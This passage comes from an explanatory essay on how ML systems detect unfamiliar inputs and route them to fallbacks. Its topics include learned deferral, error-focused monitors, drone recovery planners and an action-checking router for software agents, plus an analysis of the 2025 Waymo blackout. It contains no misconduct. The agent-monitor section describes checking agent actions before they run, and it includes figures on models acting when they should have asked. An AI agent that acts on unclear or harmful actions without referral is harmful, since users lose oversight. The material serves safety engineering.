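Suppose a mistake costs \$1,000 and the doctor's time costs \$40 per scan. If the model has an 8% chance of error on a scan, letting it answer costs \$80 on average. If the doctor is wrong on 3% of such scans, deferring costs \$70 on average (\$30 in mistakes and \$40 in time), so the system should defer. If the doctor is wrong on 5%, deferring costs \$90, so the model should answer even though the doctor is more accurate. With several experts, the system picks the one with the lowest total cost.

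Developers train the deferral rule on past cases with known answers from the expert. Most methods assume that the expert's skill stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that fatigue and cognitive biases make it vary over time. Their system also takes the expert's recent successes and failures as input, so it can defer less to someone whose answers have become worse. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, it adapted to such changes better than earlier methods.

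*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies experts who are sometimes unavailable. In one simulation, two experts each knew different classes and a third only guessed. The system learned to send inputs to experts who could answer them, and overall accuracy fell only slightly when the experts were available less often.

A deferral rule is itself a model trained mostly on ordinary cases, so it can also fail on outliers. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned deferral with deferral based on the model's uncertainty, using medical images corrupted with noise or blur. On the corrupted images, the learned methods became more sensitive to the cost settings. Lowering the cost of deferral sometimes made one of them defer *less*, and in one case correctly classified images were consistently deferred instead of misclassified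 ones.

The expert's error rate on outliers is also hard to estimate. Training cases that contain no outliers show how well a doctor reads ordinary scans, but not scans from an unfamiliar machine. Routing by a confidence or outlier score doesn't require an estimate of the expert's skill, though it may send the input to someone who cannot help.

### Stopping wrong answers or flagging strange inputs

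These rules don't define what a flag should mean. Guérin and colleagues want developers to judge a monitor, the component that rejects unsafe predictions, by the wrong predictions it stops rather than the outliers it finds. They call this target "out-of-model-scope" detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it answers correctly.

Their brightness experiment shows that detecting outliers can be very different from detecting errors. The classifier was 93.7% accurate on the original photographs and 80.4% accurate on brightened ones. Given 10,000 of each, a perfect outlier detector that counted every brightened photograph as an outlier would stop 1,960 wrong answers, but it would also discard 8,040 right ones and let through all 630 errors on the originals.

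Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect outlier detector for 27 sets of outliers and two networks. Even when all the outliers belonged to unseen classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. It missed a larger share when the outliers were corrupted inputs or inputs altered by an adversary. Six real monitors also ranked differently when judged on detecting errors instead of outliers, so a developer who picks a monitor by its AUROC on outliers may not get the one that stops the most errors.

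Guérin and colleagues recommend fitting a monitor only on examples that the classifier gets right. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training photographs, but these can greatly widen the region that a simple monitor treats as normal. For one such monitor, removing them raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and hardly changed the share of flags that were justified. The researchers expect the same step to help when setting thresholds. If a developer calculates conformal p-values using only examples that the model answered correctly, the guarantee limits how often the system flags an ordinary input that the model would have answered correctly.

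Later work on monitoring also aims to catch the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection, considers a monitor good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to an aircraft landing system, calls outlier detection at best a rough proxy for the model's errors.

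One reason to flag strange inputs is that nobody knows whether a model's answers are right while it is in operation. Guérin and colleagues could count errors because their test inputs had labels. A developer can also count errors for changes in brightness or blur, but not for a kind of outlier that nobody has collected yet, where strangeness may be the only warning available.

A right answer to a strange input can also be luck. A network that falls back on the average answer will be right whenever the true value is near the average, which is no reason to trust its next answer. Hodge and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The evidence in a safety case covers defined operating conditions, and engineers cannot assume that its guarantees hold outside them. A car that reads one foreign road sign correctly is still outside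 the conditions for which anyone has shown it to be safe. If the system logs that sign, its engineers can also learn that they were wrong about where the car would drive.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a test between these positions. The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes monitoring of a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation, and the paper finds that monitors for the internal representation are missing. Its own monitor discards a prediction if the internal features the model normally relies on are absent, even when the picture looks valid and the output is confident. The paper also calls such inputs "out of model scope", but defines the term differently from Guérin and colleagues. An input is out of scope if the features that should support the landing estimate are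 missing, even when the estimate is correct.

I find the argument for counting errors convincing wherever developers have labelled examples of the shift they expect.

 

When nobody has measured the model's accuracy under a shift, it is safer to route inputs by how unusual they are. The combined rule can handle both measured and unmeasured shifts through M, the cost of answering an outlier. If a mistake costs \$50 and the classifier is 80.4% accurate on brightened photographs, answering one costs \$9.80 on average, so a \$5 check is still worthwhile. If accuracy were above 90%, the system should answer, however unusual the brightness. For an outlier of an unknown kind, there is no accuracy to put into the calculation, so a cautious developer would set M at the full \$50.

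## What the separate path does with a flagged input

A fallback can deal with a flagged input in five main ways.

| Fallback | What it needs | Time it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no answer | A user or program that can go on without one | Almost none | Somebody needed an answer, or refusals become so common that people stop using the system |
| Ask a person | Someone who is available and can judge the case | Seconds to days | The person approves without looking, or decides too late |
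| Use a simpler rule | A rule that still roughly holds for unfamiliar inputs | Almost none | The rule leaves out whatever matters in this case |
| Pass to another model | A model that learned something the first one didn't | A fraction of a second to about 20 seconds | It makes the same mistake |
| Stop safely | A state in which the machine can stay, and a way to reach it | As long as stopping takes | The stopping place is dangerous or out of reach |

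Giving no answer is the easiest option to build, and the image network that learned to predict rewards used it. But a poor model can still end up handling every input that isn't refused.

### When a simple rule does better than the model

Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, compared refusing to predict with using a simple rule. Biologists switch on genes in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many pairs of genes to test them all, so they use models to predict the effects of untested pairs. The simple rule adds the measured effects of each gene alone. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 0.3 and gene B raises it by 0.2, the rule predicts 0.5 for the pair.

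An unmeasured pair is difficult for ordinary detectors because both genes are familiar and only the combination is new. Gao tried to pick out the worst tenth of the predictions made by GEARS, a neural network for this task. The nearest-neighbour distance did so with an AUROC of 0.60 and the Mahalanobis distance with 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Gao's own score measures how far the model departs from the simple rule, averaged over all G genes:

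$$s(A,B)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left|f_g(A,B)-(\delta_{A,g}+\delta_{B,g})\right|$$

Here $f_g$ is the model's prediction for gene g, and $\delta_{A,g}$ and $\delta_{B,g}$ are the measured effects of the two genes on gene g. The score equals the model's error if the two genes don't interact. When they do interact, a prediction with a high score might still be correct, but for GEARS such predictions rarely were, and the score reached an AUROC of 0.996.

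Refusing the riskiest half of the pairs cut the average error of GEARS from 0.0336 to 0.0207. The simple rule had an error of 0.0142 on all the pairs, so replacing the risky predictions with the rule's made more sense than discarding them. Gao tested this replacement for seven predictors on two datasets, choosing the threshold on some pairs and evaluating it on others. The table gives the average errors.

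| Predictor | Norman data: model alone | Norman data: with routing | Joung–Zhang data: model alone | Joung–Zhang data: with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEARS | 0.0336 | 0.0144 | 0.0512 | 0.0203 |
| GEARS + scGPT | 0.0338 | 0.0144 | 0.0500 | 0.0207 |
| scGPT | 0.0224 | 0.0144 | 0.0209 | 0.0192 |
| Transformer | 0.0215 | 0.0143 | 0.0201 | 0.0192 |
| Feedforward network | 0.0214 | 0.0144 | 0.0252 | 0.0195 |
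| CPA | 0.0175 | 0.0143 | 0.0192 | 0.0192 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0118 | 0.0122 | 0.0187 | 0.0188 |
| Simple rule for every pair | 0.0142 | – | 0.0190 | – |

Routing more than halved GEARS's errors. But in all fourteen cases it did worse than a simpler policy, which was to use the rule for every pair or, for ridge regression (itself a simple linear model), never to use it. On the Joung–Zhang data, routing by other scores beat both policies in a few cases, with CPA reaching 0.0186, for example, but the gains were small and the best score to route by varied between predictors.

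A perfect router would not have helped GEARS either, because the rule was more accurate than GEARS on every pair. So before building a router, a developer should check whether the fallback is more accurate than the model on every unfamiliar input. If it is, all of those inputs should go to the fallback.

The rule beat the neural networks even though it ignores interactions, which accounted for 68% of the total effect in the Norman data. The networks did predict interactions, but mostly the wrong ones. The result depends on which genes matter to the user. On the 20 most strongly affected genes, GEARS beat the rule for a quarter of the pairs, and the AUROC of Gao's score fell to 0.62. The rule also needs a measurement of each gene alone, so it cannot be used for a gene that nobody has tested.

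### A second model with the same blind spot

A system can also pass the input to another model, which helps only if that model fails on different inputs. GEARS + scGPT, in the second row of the table, starts from gene representations taken from scGPT, a model pretrained on single-cell data. Its errors are still almost the same as those of GEARS, so sending flagged pairs from one to the other would have achieved very little.

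Both versions use a graph that links genes whose activity tends to rise and fall together. Gao found that GEARS made larger corrections for highly connected genes, whether or not it had evidence about the gene pair. Removing the graph cut its error from 0.0336 to 0.0228. Pretraining on more cells did not remove this source of error, because the model still used the graph.

The same problem can arise with any two models trained on the same labels. A larger cat-dog classifier has no label for a fox either, so it misclassifies every fox the smaller one passes to it. Developers therefore need to test a fallback on inputs the detector flags, and to look for a second model with different data, sensors or labels.

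### Models that fail to choose "Other"

In some systems, a model also chooses the fallback. Typed decision models are language models that pick one option from a fixed list and return a probability for every option. Companies use them to route requests, and the list often includes an option such as "Other" for requests that need a person or a more capable model.

In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models choose "Other" when the instructions require it. Each request listed all the possible categories, of which 15 had their own option and the rest belonged under "Other". The researchers wrote four requests for every input. The right category had its own option in two of them and belonged under "Other" in the remaining two. Within each pair, one request defined "Other" by listing its categories, and the other defined it equivalently as everything without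 its own option.

One input was the question "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?", which belongs in the category for distances. These are the choices of Intern-Decision, one of the models tested:

| Does "distance" have its own option? | Definition of "Other" | Correct choice | Intern's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | List of categories | Distance | Distance |
| Yes | Everything without an option | Distance | Distance |
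| No | List of categories | Other | Other |
| No | Everything without an option | Other | Mountain |

Xie and colleagues tested four models of about 4 billion parameters on three datasets. The models got between 18% and 81% of inputs right in all four requests, depending on the model and dataset. The lowest figure was for Intern on TREC50, a set of 500 questions in 50 categories. In a separate test with all the categories available, Intern had classified 329 of these questions correctly. On those 329, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the question's category was an option, but only 23.1% of the time when the right answer was "Other", defined as everything without its own option.

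Telling a model the category didn't solve the problem. Another model, JevK5, was always right when it was given the category and the category had its own option. When the category had no option of its own, JevK5 chose "Other" in 71% of cases if the request listed the categories, but in only 15% if it used the other definition. Some combinations worked well. Kev, given only the category, was right in both situations for at least 98% of a set of banking questions.

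A further test resembled the cost rules for routing. The models received quality estimates for a fast and a slow system, $q_{\text{fast}}$ and $q_{\text{slow}}$, and an extra cost c. They had to defer to the slow system only if

$$q_{\text{slow}}-\lambda c>q_{\text{fast}}$$

Xie and colleagues changed only the weight λ, so that the same input required a different choice. None of the four models chose correctly both times for any input, and two of them always chose the fast system. When the researchers gave the models the results of the arithmetic, those failures disappeared for two models, Kev and JevK5.

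This suggests doing the comparison in ordinary program code. For TREC50, a program that looked up the right option from Intern's predicted category handled both situations correctly for 65.8% of inputs, compared with 21.0% when Intern chose the option itself. But the program also sent 22.8% of questions to "Other" when they had their own option, because Intern had misclassified them. Lowering the threshold for choosing "Other" also led to mistakes of this kind. It raised the share of questions belonging in "Other" that Intern put there from 22.6% to 75.6%, but unnecessary uses of "Other" rose from 1.4% to 20.6%.

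The request named every category, so these inputs were not outliers in the usual sense. With real outliers, a model would also have to recognise that no category fits. The models were also small, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. But the errors show that adding an "Other" option does not give a system a working fallback.

### Switching to a safety controller

A moving machine can't simply decline to act. According to Hodge and colleagues, the usual responses to an alarm are to call a human operator or to continue in a safe mode with reduced performance. They describe a system by Musau and colleagues that switches between two controllers. A neural network normally drives, while a separate program calculates every state the machine could reach within a short time. If any of those states is unsafe, a simpler safety controller takes over.

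For a car that can always brake, the calculation is short. With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, the stopping distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop, so the safety controller must take over before an obstacle is closer than that. Engineers can check a controller like this mathematically because it does one simple thing, whereas a neural network may have millions of weights.

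This approach doesn't require the system to recognise an outlier. If the network steers towards a wall, the switch happens whether the picture was strange or familiar. But the guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If ice halves the braking rate, the car needs 90 metres to stop, and a switch at 50 metres comes too late. If the car's cameras and software fail to detect an object, the safety controller won't brake for it either, even though it contains no neural network.

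Stopping can also cause harm. A car that halts on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps driving, and many cars stopping at once can block traffic, as Waymo's driverless taxis did during a blackout in San Francisco. A drone has no brake, so it has to hover or find somewhere to land.

### Keeping several escape plans open

Choosing where to land may require general knowledge, for example that a burning roof is unsafe. Large language models can supply much of this knowledge but can take too long to respond. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called AESOP that deals with this delay.

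AESOP turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored descriptions of ordinary flights. A small model does this in about 0.03 seconds on a drone's computer. If the scene is too different from all of them, a large language model decides whether the drone can continue or should go to one of several recovery areas that engineers defined in advance.

While the drone waits for an answer, it must not fly somewhere from which it can no longer reach those areas. AESOP therefore plans a path to each one and requires all the paths to begin with the same K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take:

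$$u^{i}_{t:t+K}=u^{j}_{t:t+K}\quad\text{for all recovery plans } i,j$$

Here $u^i$ is the sequence of control commands in plan i. The drone can follow the shared steps before it has chosen a plan, and it usually slows down as it does. Sinha and colleagues proved that it will reach the chosen area within a fixed time if at least one recovery plan was feasible at the start, the equations for the drone's motion are right, and the language model answers within K steps.

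In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone that started planning its recovery only after the alarm reached the chosen area 15% of the time. A drone that kept recovery plans ready but ignored the language model's delay reached it 23% of the time, and one using AESOP reached it every time. The difference between the last two results shows how much the delay matters, but reaching the chosen area is useful only if it was a good choice.

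In a separate test with written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 intervened in 65% of the dangerous situations when it answered at once and in 89% when it first reasoned step by step. With reasoning, it still chose to carry on in 11% of the dangerous situations, and it intervened in 10% of the harmless ones.

Reasoning takes time, though. The drone simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, and a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers less than 4 metres in that time. When Sinha and colleagues timed GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning from the drone's computer, answers took 18.9 seconds on average, long enough to fly 47 metres at the same speed. Newer models may be faster, but the developer still has to make K long enough for the slowest answer and the worst network connection. If K is too long, there may be no shared path that keeps every area within reach.

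### Thinking about danger before the alarm

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, moved the slow reasoning to before an alarm. With their system, FORTRESS, engineers write only general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof, and don't have to mark each recovery area by hand. During normal flight, a model that handles both images and text searches the camera image for suitable places, and the system stores their coordinates.

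Another model lists ways in which things could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS measures the distance between each of these failure modes and descriptions of scenes known to be safe. It then sets a threshold $\Delta_\phi$ for each failure mode φ so that most safe descriptions lie further away. A new place with description ω counts as dangerous if

$$d(\omega,\phi)<\Delta_\phi$$

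for any failure mode. A person and a ladder may each be safe for a walking robot to approach, for example, while a person on a ladder is close to "worker injury". The threshold is set from ordinary data alone, like a conformal threshold. With ten failure modes there are ten chances of a false alarm, so the total rate can be up to ten times the rate for one.

After an alarm, the system plans a path to one of the stored places and keeps away from anything dangerous. If it can't find a safe path, it tries another place or strategy. On a drone's computer, the two stages took these times:

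| Step | When it happens | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | Before the alarm | 5.8 seconds |
| List failure modes | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 seconds |
| Check whether a place is dangerous | After the alarm | 0.011 seconds |
| Plan the path | After the alarm | 1.28 seconds |

Ganai and colleagues report that FORTRESS planned safe landings more often than AESOP in a simulated city. AESOP does not avoid dangerous places on the way to a recovery area, so the comparison mainly shows the value of avoiding them.

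The danger check was less reliable. The researchers tested it on data from a walking robot in a room under construction, using three models to turn descriptions into numbers. With the best model, the average of the check's accuracy on safe descriptions and its accuracy on dangerous ones was 90%, but it still missed 18% of the dangerous ones. The averages for the other two models were 73% and 66%. The model that did best on the robot data came last on artificial data about boats. A developer who chose from the boat results would have picked a model that missed 41% of the dangers around the robot. Asking a reasoning model directly gave up to 87% on the robot data, so the advantage of FORTRESS there was mostly speed.

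FORTRESS also treats dangers as fixed circles, so it does not account for wind or moving obstacles. Both FORTRESS and AESOP start only when a detector flags an input, so neither can help with an outlier that the detector misses.

### Acting, asking or refusing

A software agent is a language model that acts through other programs, for example by sending emails or deleting files. It can usually wait for an answer, so asking a person is more practical than it is in a moving car. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check each action before the agent carries it out. The model can let the action run, refer it to the user or block it. Referral is meant for actions that aren't harmful in themselves but whose target or purpose is unclear.

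The router computes a probability for each choice. It refuses if refusing is at least as probable as either alternative. Otherwise it lets the agent act only if

$$\frac{p_{\text{act}}}{p_{\text{act}}+p_{\text{ask}}}\ge\tau$$

Raising the threshold τ makes the agent ask more questions, and a developer can change τ without retraining the model. If acting has a probability of 60% and asking 30%, the ratio is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.67, so the agent acts at τ = 0.5 but asks at τ = 0.7.

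Chen and colleagues trained the router on actions in eight business services and on examples from other test collections. They then tested it on Mailu, an email service they had kept out of training. The router chose correctly for 91.0% of actions in the ordinary test and 85.4% of those on Mailu. The table compares it with two general models that were not trained for this task.

| On the unfamiliar email service | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
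|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice | 85.4% | 80.8% | 76.3% |
| Asked when it should have let the agent act | 16.5% | 11.5% | 30.9% |
| Let the agent act when it should have asked | 7.7% | 20.5% | 7.7% |

On familiar services, both of Safety Sentry's error rates had been about 5%, so most of the decline on Mailu was in extra questions, which are usually the safer kind of error. The lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain than it looks, because the percentages fit a test of 198 actions, where the difference in accuracy would be nine decisions. In a test of that size, over-asking rates of 16.49% and 11.54% also can't both come from the same set of actions, so the rows for the two kinds of error can only be compared roughly.

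The right choice can also depend on the user. One person may want to confirm every irreversible change, while another has approved a routine one in advance. When such a preference reversed the right choice, Safety Sentry chose correctly 87.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The check added 1.6 seconds to each step, while the agent's own work took 3.8 seconds.

### What happens after the question

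In all these figures, a question to the user counts as a success, whatever the user then does. Chen and colleagues cite human-factors research from the 1990s onward on the risk that frequent alarms make people trust the machine too readily or stop paying attention. They did not test the router with human reviewers, so their results show when the router sends a question but don't measure how much harm those questions prevent.

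The user who reviews flagged actions can easily let through more harmful ones than the router does. Suppose 100 actions would each cause damage if not stopped. At the rate measured on Mailu, the router would let about 8 through. If the user saw the other 92 and approved one in five without reading them, about 18 more would go through. Getting the user to read the questions would then help more than improving the router further.

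When real outliers are rare, reviewers find it harder to read flagged inputs carefully because most of them are false alarms. In the earlier example of a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, a reviewer would see about 62 ordinary inputs for every real outlier. Safety Sentry writes a reason and a specific question for the user, which could make each review quicker. LlamaGuard 3, an existing safety model, took 0.15 seconds per step but returned little more than "safe" or "unsafe", so the user had to work out what was wrong.

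In a moving machine, the person may not have time to understand the situation. A car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres while its driver spends five seconds looking up and working out what is wrong. AESOP's shared path solves the same problem for a slow language model. The principle also applies to people, so the machine should slow down, hover or stop somewhere safe before asking for help. If it can't do that on its own, it is relying on the person to stop it in an emergency.

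## Why detection and fallback must be built before they are needed

A system can route an outlier only if its detector, threshold and fallback already exist when the outlier arrives. Developers could still release a good model first and add the rest once they have seen what goes wrong. The argument against waiting has five premises:

- A confident wrong answer raises no alarm, so the first outlier may pass unnoticed.
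- A threshold depends on ordinary data that someone has to collect beforehand.
- A fallback needs staff, spare capacity and practice.
- Some first failures do permanent damage.
- Outliers often arrive together.

Mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed when nobody checks the answer soon afterwards. If a fraud detector wrongly approves an unusual payment with 99% confidence, the bank may find out weeks later from a customer, or never. But when a driverless taxi stops in the middle of an intersection, people nearby notice. For failures that visible, the case for building a detector early has to rest on the harm they cause.

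The need for ordinary data rarely justifies a long delay in building a detector. A busy payment system collects the 999 examples needed for a 0.1% threshold within minutes, though a hospital may need months to collect as many scans of a rare condition. Data gathered after release may also contain unnoticed outliers, which can make a detector much less accurate.

How much a first failure matters depends on the application. If a photo app labels a frog as a cat, its developers can fix the error in the next update. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, regulators revoked its permit, and the company eventually closed.

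A developer can weigh these considerations with a rough inequality. Let p be the chance that a harmful kind of outlier arrives, L the damage it does before anyone can respond, and R the cost of repairs afterwards. Early defences cost F, including their false alarms, and prevent a share d of the loss. They are worth building when

$$F < p\,d\,(L+R)$$

With p = 50%, d = 40%, L = \$1 million and R = \$300,000, the defences save \$260,000 on average, so a developer should build them if they cost \$200,000. If L were only \$100,000, they would save \$80,000, and waiting would be cheaper.

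Outliers arrive together when they share a cause or when many copies of one model encounter the same scene. According to *איבדו שליטה*, a report by the Israeli news site ynet, at least 13 driverless Waymo taxis entered closed roadworks in April and May 2026, seven of them in the San Francisco area on a single day. Thirteen human drivers would probably not have made the same mistake, but the taxis all ran similar software. A common cause can also overwhelm a fallback that easily handles one case at a time, and this had already happened to Waymo.

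### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo's self-driving cars treat a traffic signal without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The employee gives advice but does not drive the car.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to its robotaxi regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals went dark at noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections.

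At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck headed to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 and began parking or recalling its cars. At 8:24, the chief executive wrote that all the reported locations were clear. Service resumed in most of the city the next day.

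Three days after the blackout, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* said that the company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that the requests had worked in smaller outages. More figures came out at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, which the county's transportation authority (SFCTA) and the news site The Voice of San Francisco both covered.

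| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that the cars crossed | Waymo |
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes by cars that needed outside help | Waymo |
| 63 | Cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand | SFCTA |
| 40 minutes | Delay to an ambulance | SFCTA |
| 31 | Calls from the city's emergency department to Waymo's hotline | The Voice of San Francisco |
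| 53 minutes | Time one city employee spent on hold | The Voice of San Francisco |

Some accounts mix these figures up. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing counts stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the remaining 4% or so matches the 63 retrievals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives 63 as the number of cars stopped in intersections. None of these figures shows how many cars blocked a street because nobody had answered their request.

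The blackout does not support the premise about unnoticed mistakes, because the cars that sent requests for help had detected their own uncertainty. The designers had also planned for dark traffic signals. The number of simultaneous requests was unprecedented, but it was an outlier for the fleet as a whole, not for any single car. Waymo added an alert for such a surge only afterwards.

### How a queue gets out of hand

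A backlog of help requests can form quickly. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every ten hours on average, and each request takes an operator one minute. The fleet sends 100 requests an hour and ten operators can handle 600, so the cars hardly ever wait. If a blackout makes requests fifty times as frequent, 5,000 arrive in an hour and the backlog starts to grow by 4,400 an hour.

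That growth slows down, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If N cars are waiting, the other 1,000 − N each send five requests an hour, so

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=5\,(1000-N)-600 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad N(t)=880\,(1-e^{-5t})$$

with t in hours.

| Time since the blackout began | Cars waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70 |
| 10 minutes | 498 |
| 30 minutes | 808 |
| 1 hour | 874 |

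The backlog levels off at 880 cars because the 120 still moving send 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the operators can clear. A car that joins the queue then waits 88 minutes. If the power returns after an hour, the operators need about another hour and a half to free everyone.

Hiring more staff would be expensive, since the company would need 84 operators to keep up with 5,000 requests an hour. Sending the cars a message about the blackout could work better. If it prevented nine in ten requests, the original ten operators could handle the remaining 500 an hour. The cars could also pull over before sending a request, which would not shorten the queue but would keep the street open.

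Each of these remedies has to exist before the blackout, because half the fleet is waiting ten minutes after it starts. The surge is easy to detect because requests rise from fewer than two a minute in normal operation to about 80 in the first minute of the blackout.

Waymo's staffing was better than in this example, if its later figures are a guide. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. At one minute per request, 70 people could clear 4,200 requests an hour, so even if all 7,000 dark signals had each led to a request, they could have cleared them in 100 minutes. A backlog did form, so the requests probably took longer than a minute, or fewer people were free to answer them, or the company distributed the requests badly.

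In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers poor assignment of requests to operators a possible cause of the jams. He has seen robotaxi companies use inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, and warns that such systems can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other, so an operator who answered requests in order of arrival might release a car that could not move until somebody released the one in front.

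For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help. All seven refused to answer, so outsiders can't settle the question.

### What Waymo changed and what critics wanted

Waymo described two technical changes in its filing. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company also mentioned more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It did not say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies.

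Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. The filing largely supports his assessment. He also thinks regulators should require a company that mishandled a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations.

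Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite lesson, telling CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human involvement would be safer. CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and disconnected the cars, but in its filing Waymo blames the number of requests.

An earthquake could well disable the network and the traffic signals at once, and then remote staff could not reach the cars, no matter how many were on call. So the cars' ability to get out of the way without help seems a more basic requirement than backup staff. Remote staff would still have to help cars that can't find a place to stop.

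### Objections to building in advance

Critics of early defences usually dispute one of the quantities in the inequality. Some say that d, the share of losses prevented, will be small because nobody can list unknown cases in advance. Hodge and colleagues partly agree, noting that traditional safety engineering relies on knowing most of the hazards beforehand, which is unrealistic for a machine in an open environment. Nobody can therefore credibly promise to catch every outlier.

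But a conformal threshold needs no list of outliers, and a car can pull over without identifying the problem. Developers can also list effects instead of causes, since many different events could cut the network, disable a camera, overload the staff or leave a car with nowhere to stop. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that Waymo cars ran out of power in heavy traffic and blocked streets again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. An update for handling dark traffic signals could not have prevented that, but a plan for clearing many stranded cars quickly would have helped both times.

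False alarms raise F, and reviewers who see too many of them stop paying attention. In San Francisco the checks did harm, because cars that could often cross safely stood in the road waiting for permission. Chow's rule routes an input to the fallback when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the fallback. It can account for delays if the fallback's cost rises with the length of the queue. Suppose a mistake costs \$100,000, an immediate check costs \$5 and each minute of waiting adds \$1. With no wait, a car should request a check if its chance of a mistake is above 1 in 20,000. With an 88-minute wait the check costs \$93, so the car should request one only if that chance is above about 1 in 1,100.

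Reducing requests for human help when demand is high is safe only if the developer has measured how well the model performs in those conditions. Waymo had evidence from thousands of successful crossings. In a scene that nobody has tested, the car should pull over.

Money spent on a better model may also reduce p more than a detector would reduce the damage. This is right for hazards that are known and fairly common, such as dark signals and roadworks. They belong in the training data and in the tests, and a car that handles them well does not need outside help. But a better model can still be confidently wrong about whatever it has not learned, and Krumpl and colleagues found that higher accuracy does not reliably make outliers easier to detect.

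Such improvements can be slow to work, as Waymo's experience with flooding shows. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and it updated the software. Another then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo still needed a fallback in November, after six months of work on the model. Heavy rain left its cars standing in San Francisco's streets, and Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company suspended service there.

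The remaining objection is that industries such as aviation became safe by learning from accidents, which keeps L and R low in the long run. Learning from accidents works when the first failures are survivable, companies share what happened and the lessons apply to the next case. Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic signals within weeks. But Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that on 9 January 2026 the company refused to tell its regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

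Waymo's record with roadworks is worse. After the 13 incidents in spring, it recalled almost 3,900 cars in June for a software update, yet on 5 November three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101. Learning from incidents also depends on noticing them, which is a reason to have a detector that logs strange inputs from the first day.

### What developers can test beforehand

Hodge and colleagues say developers should design monitors before release. By then, they should also decide what the system will do immediately after each alarm, how developers will assess the problem's severity, and how they will correct it. They can use four kinds of test to check whether these plans work.

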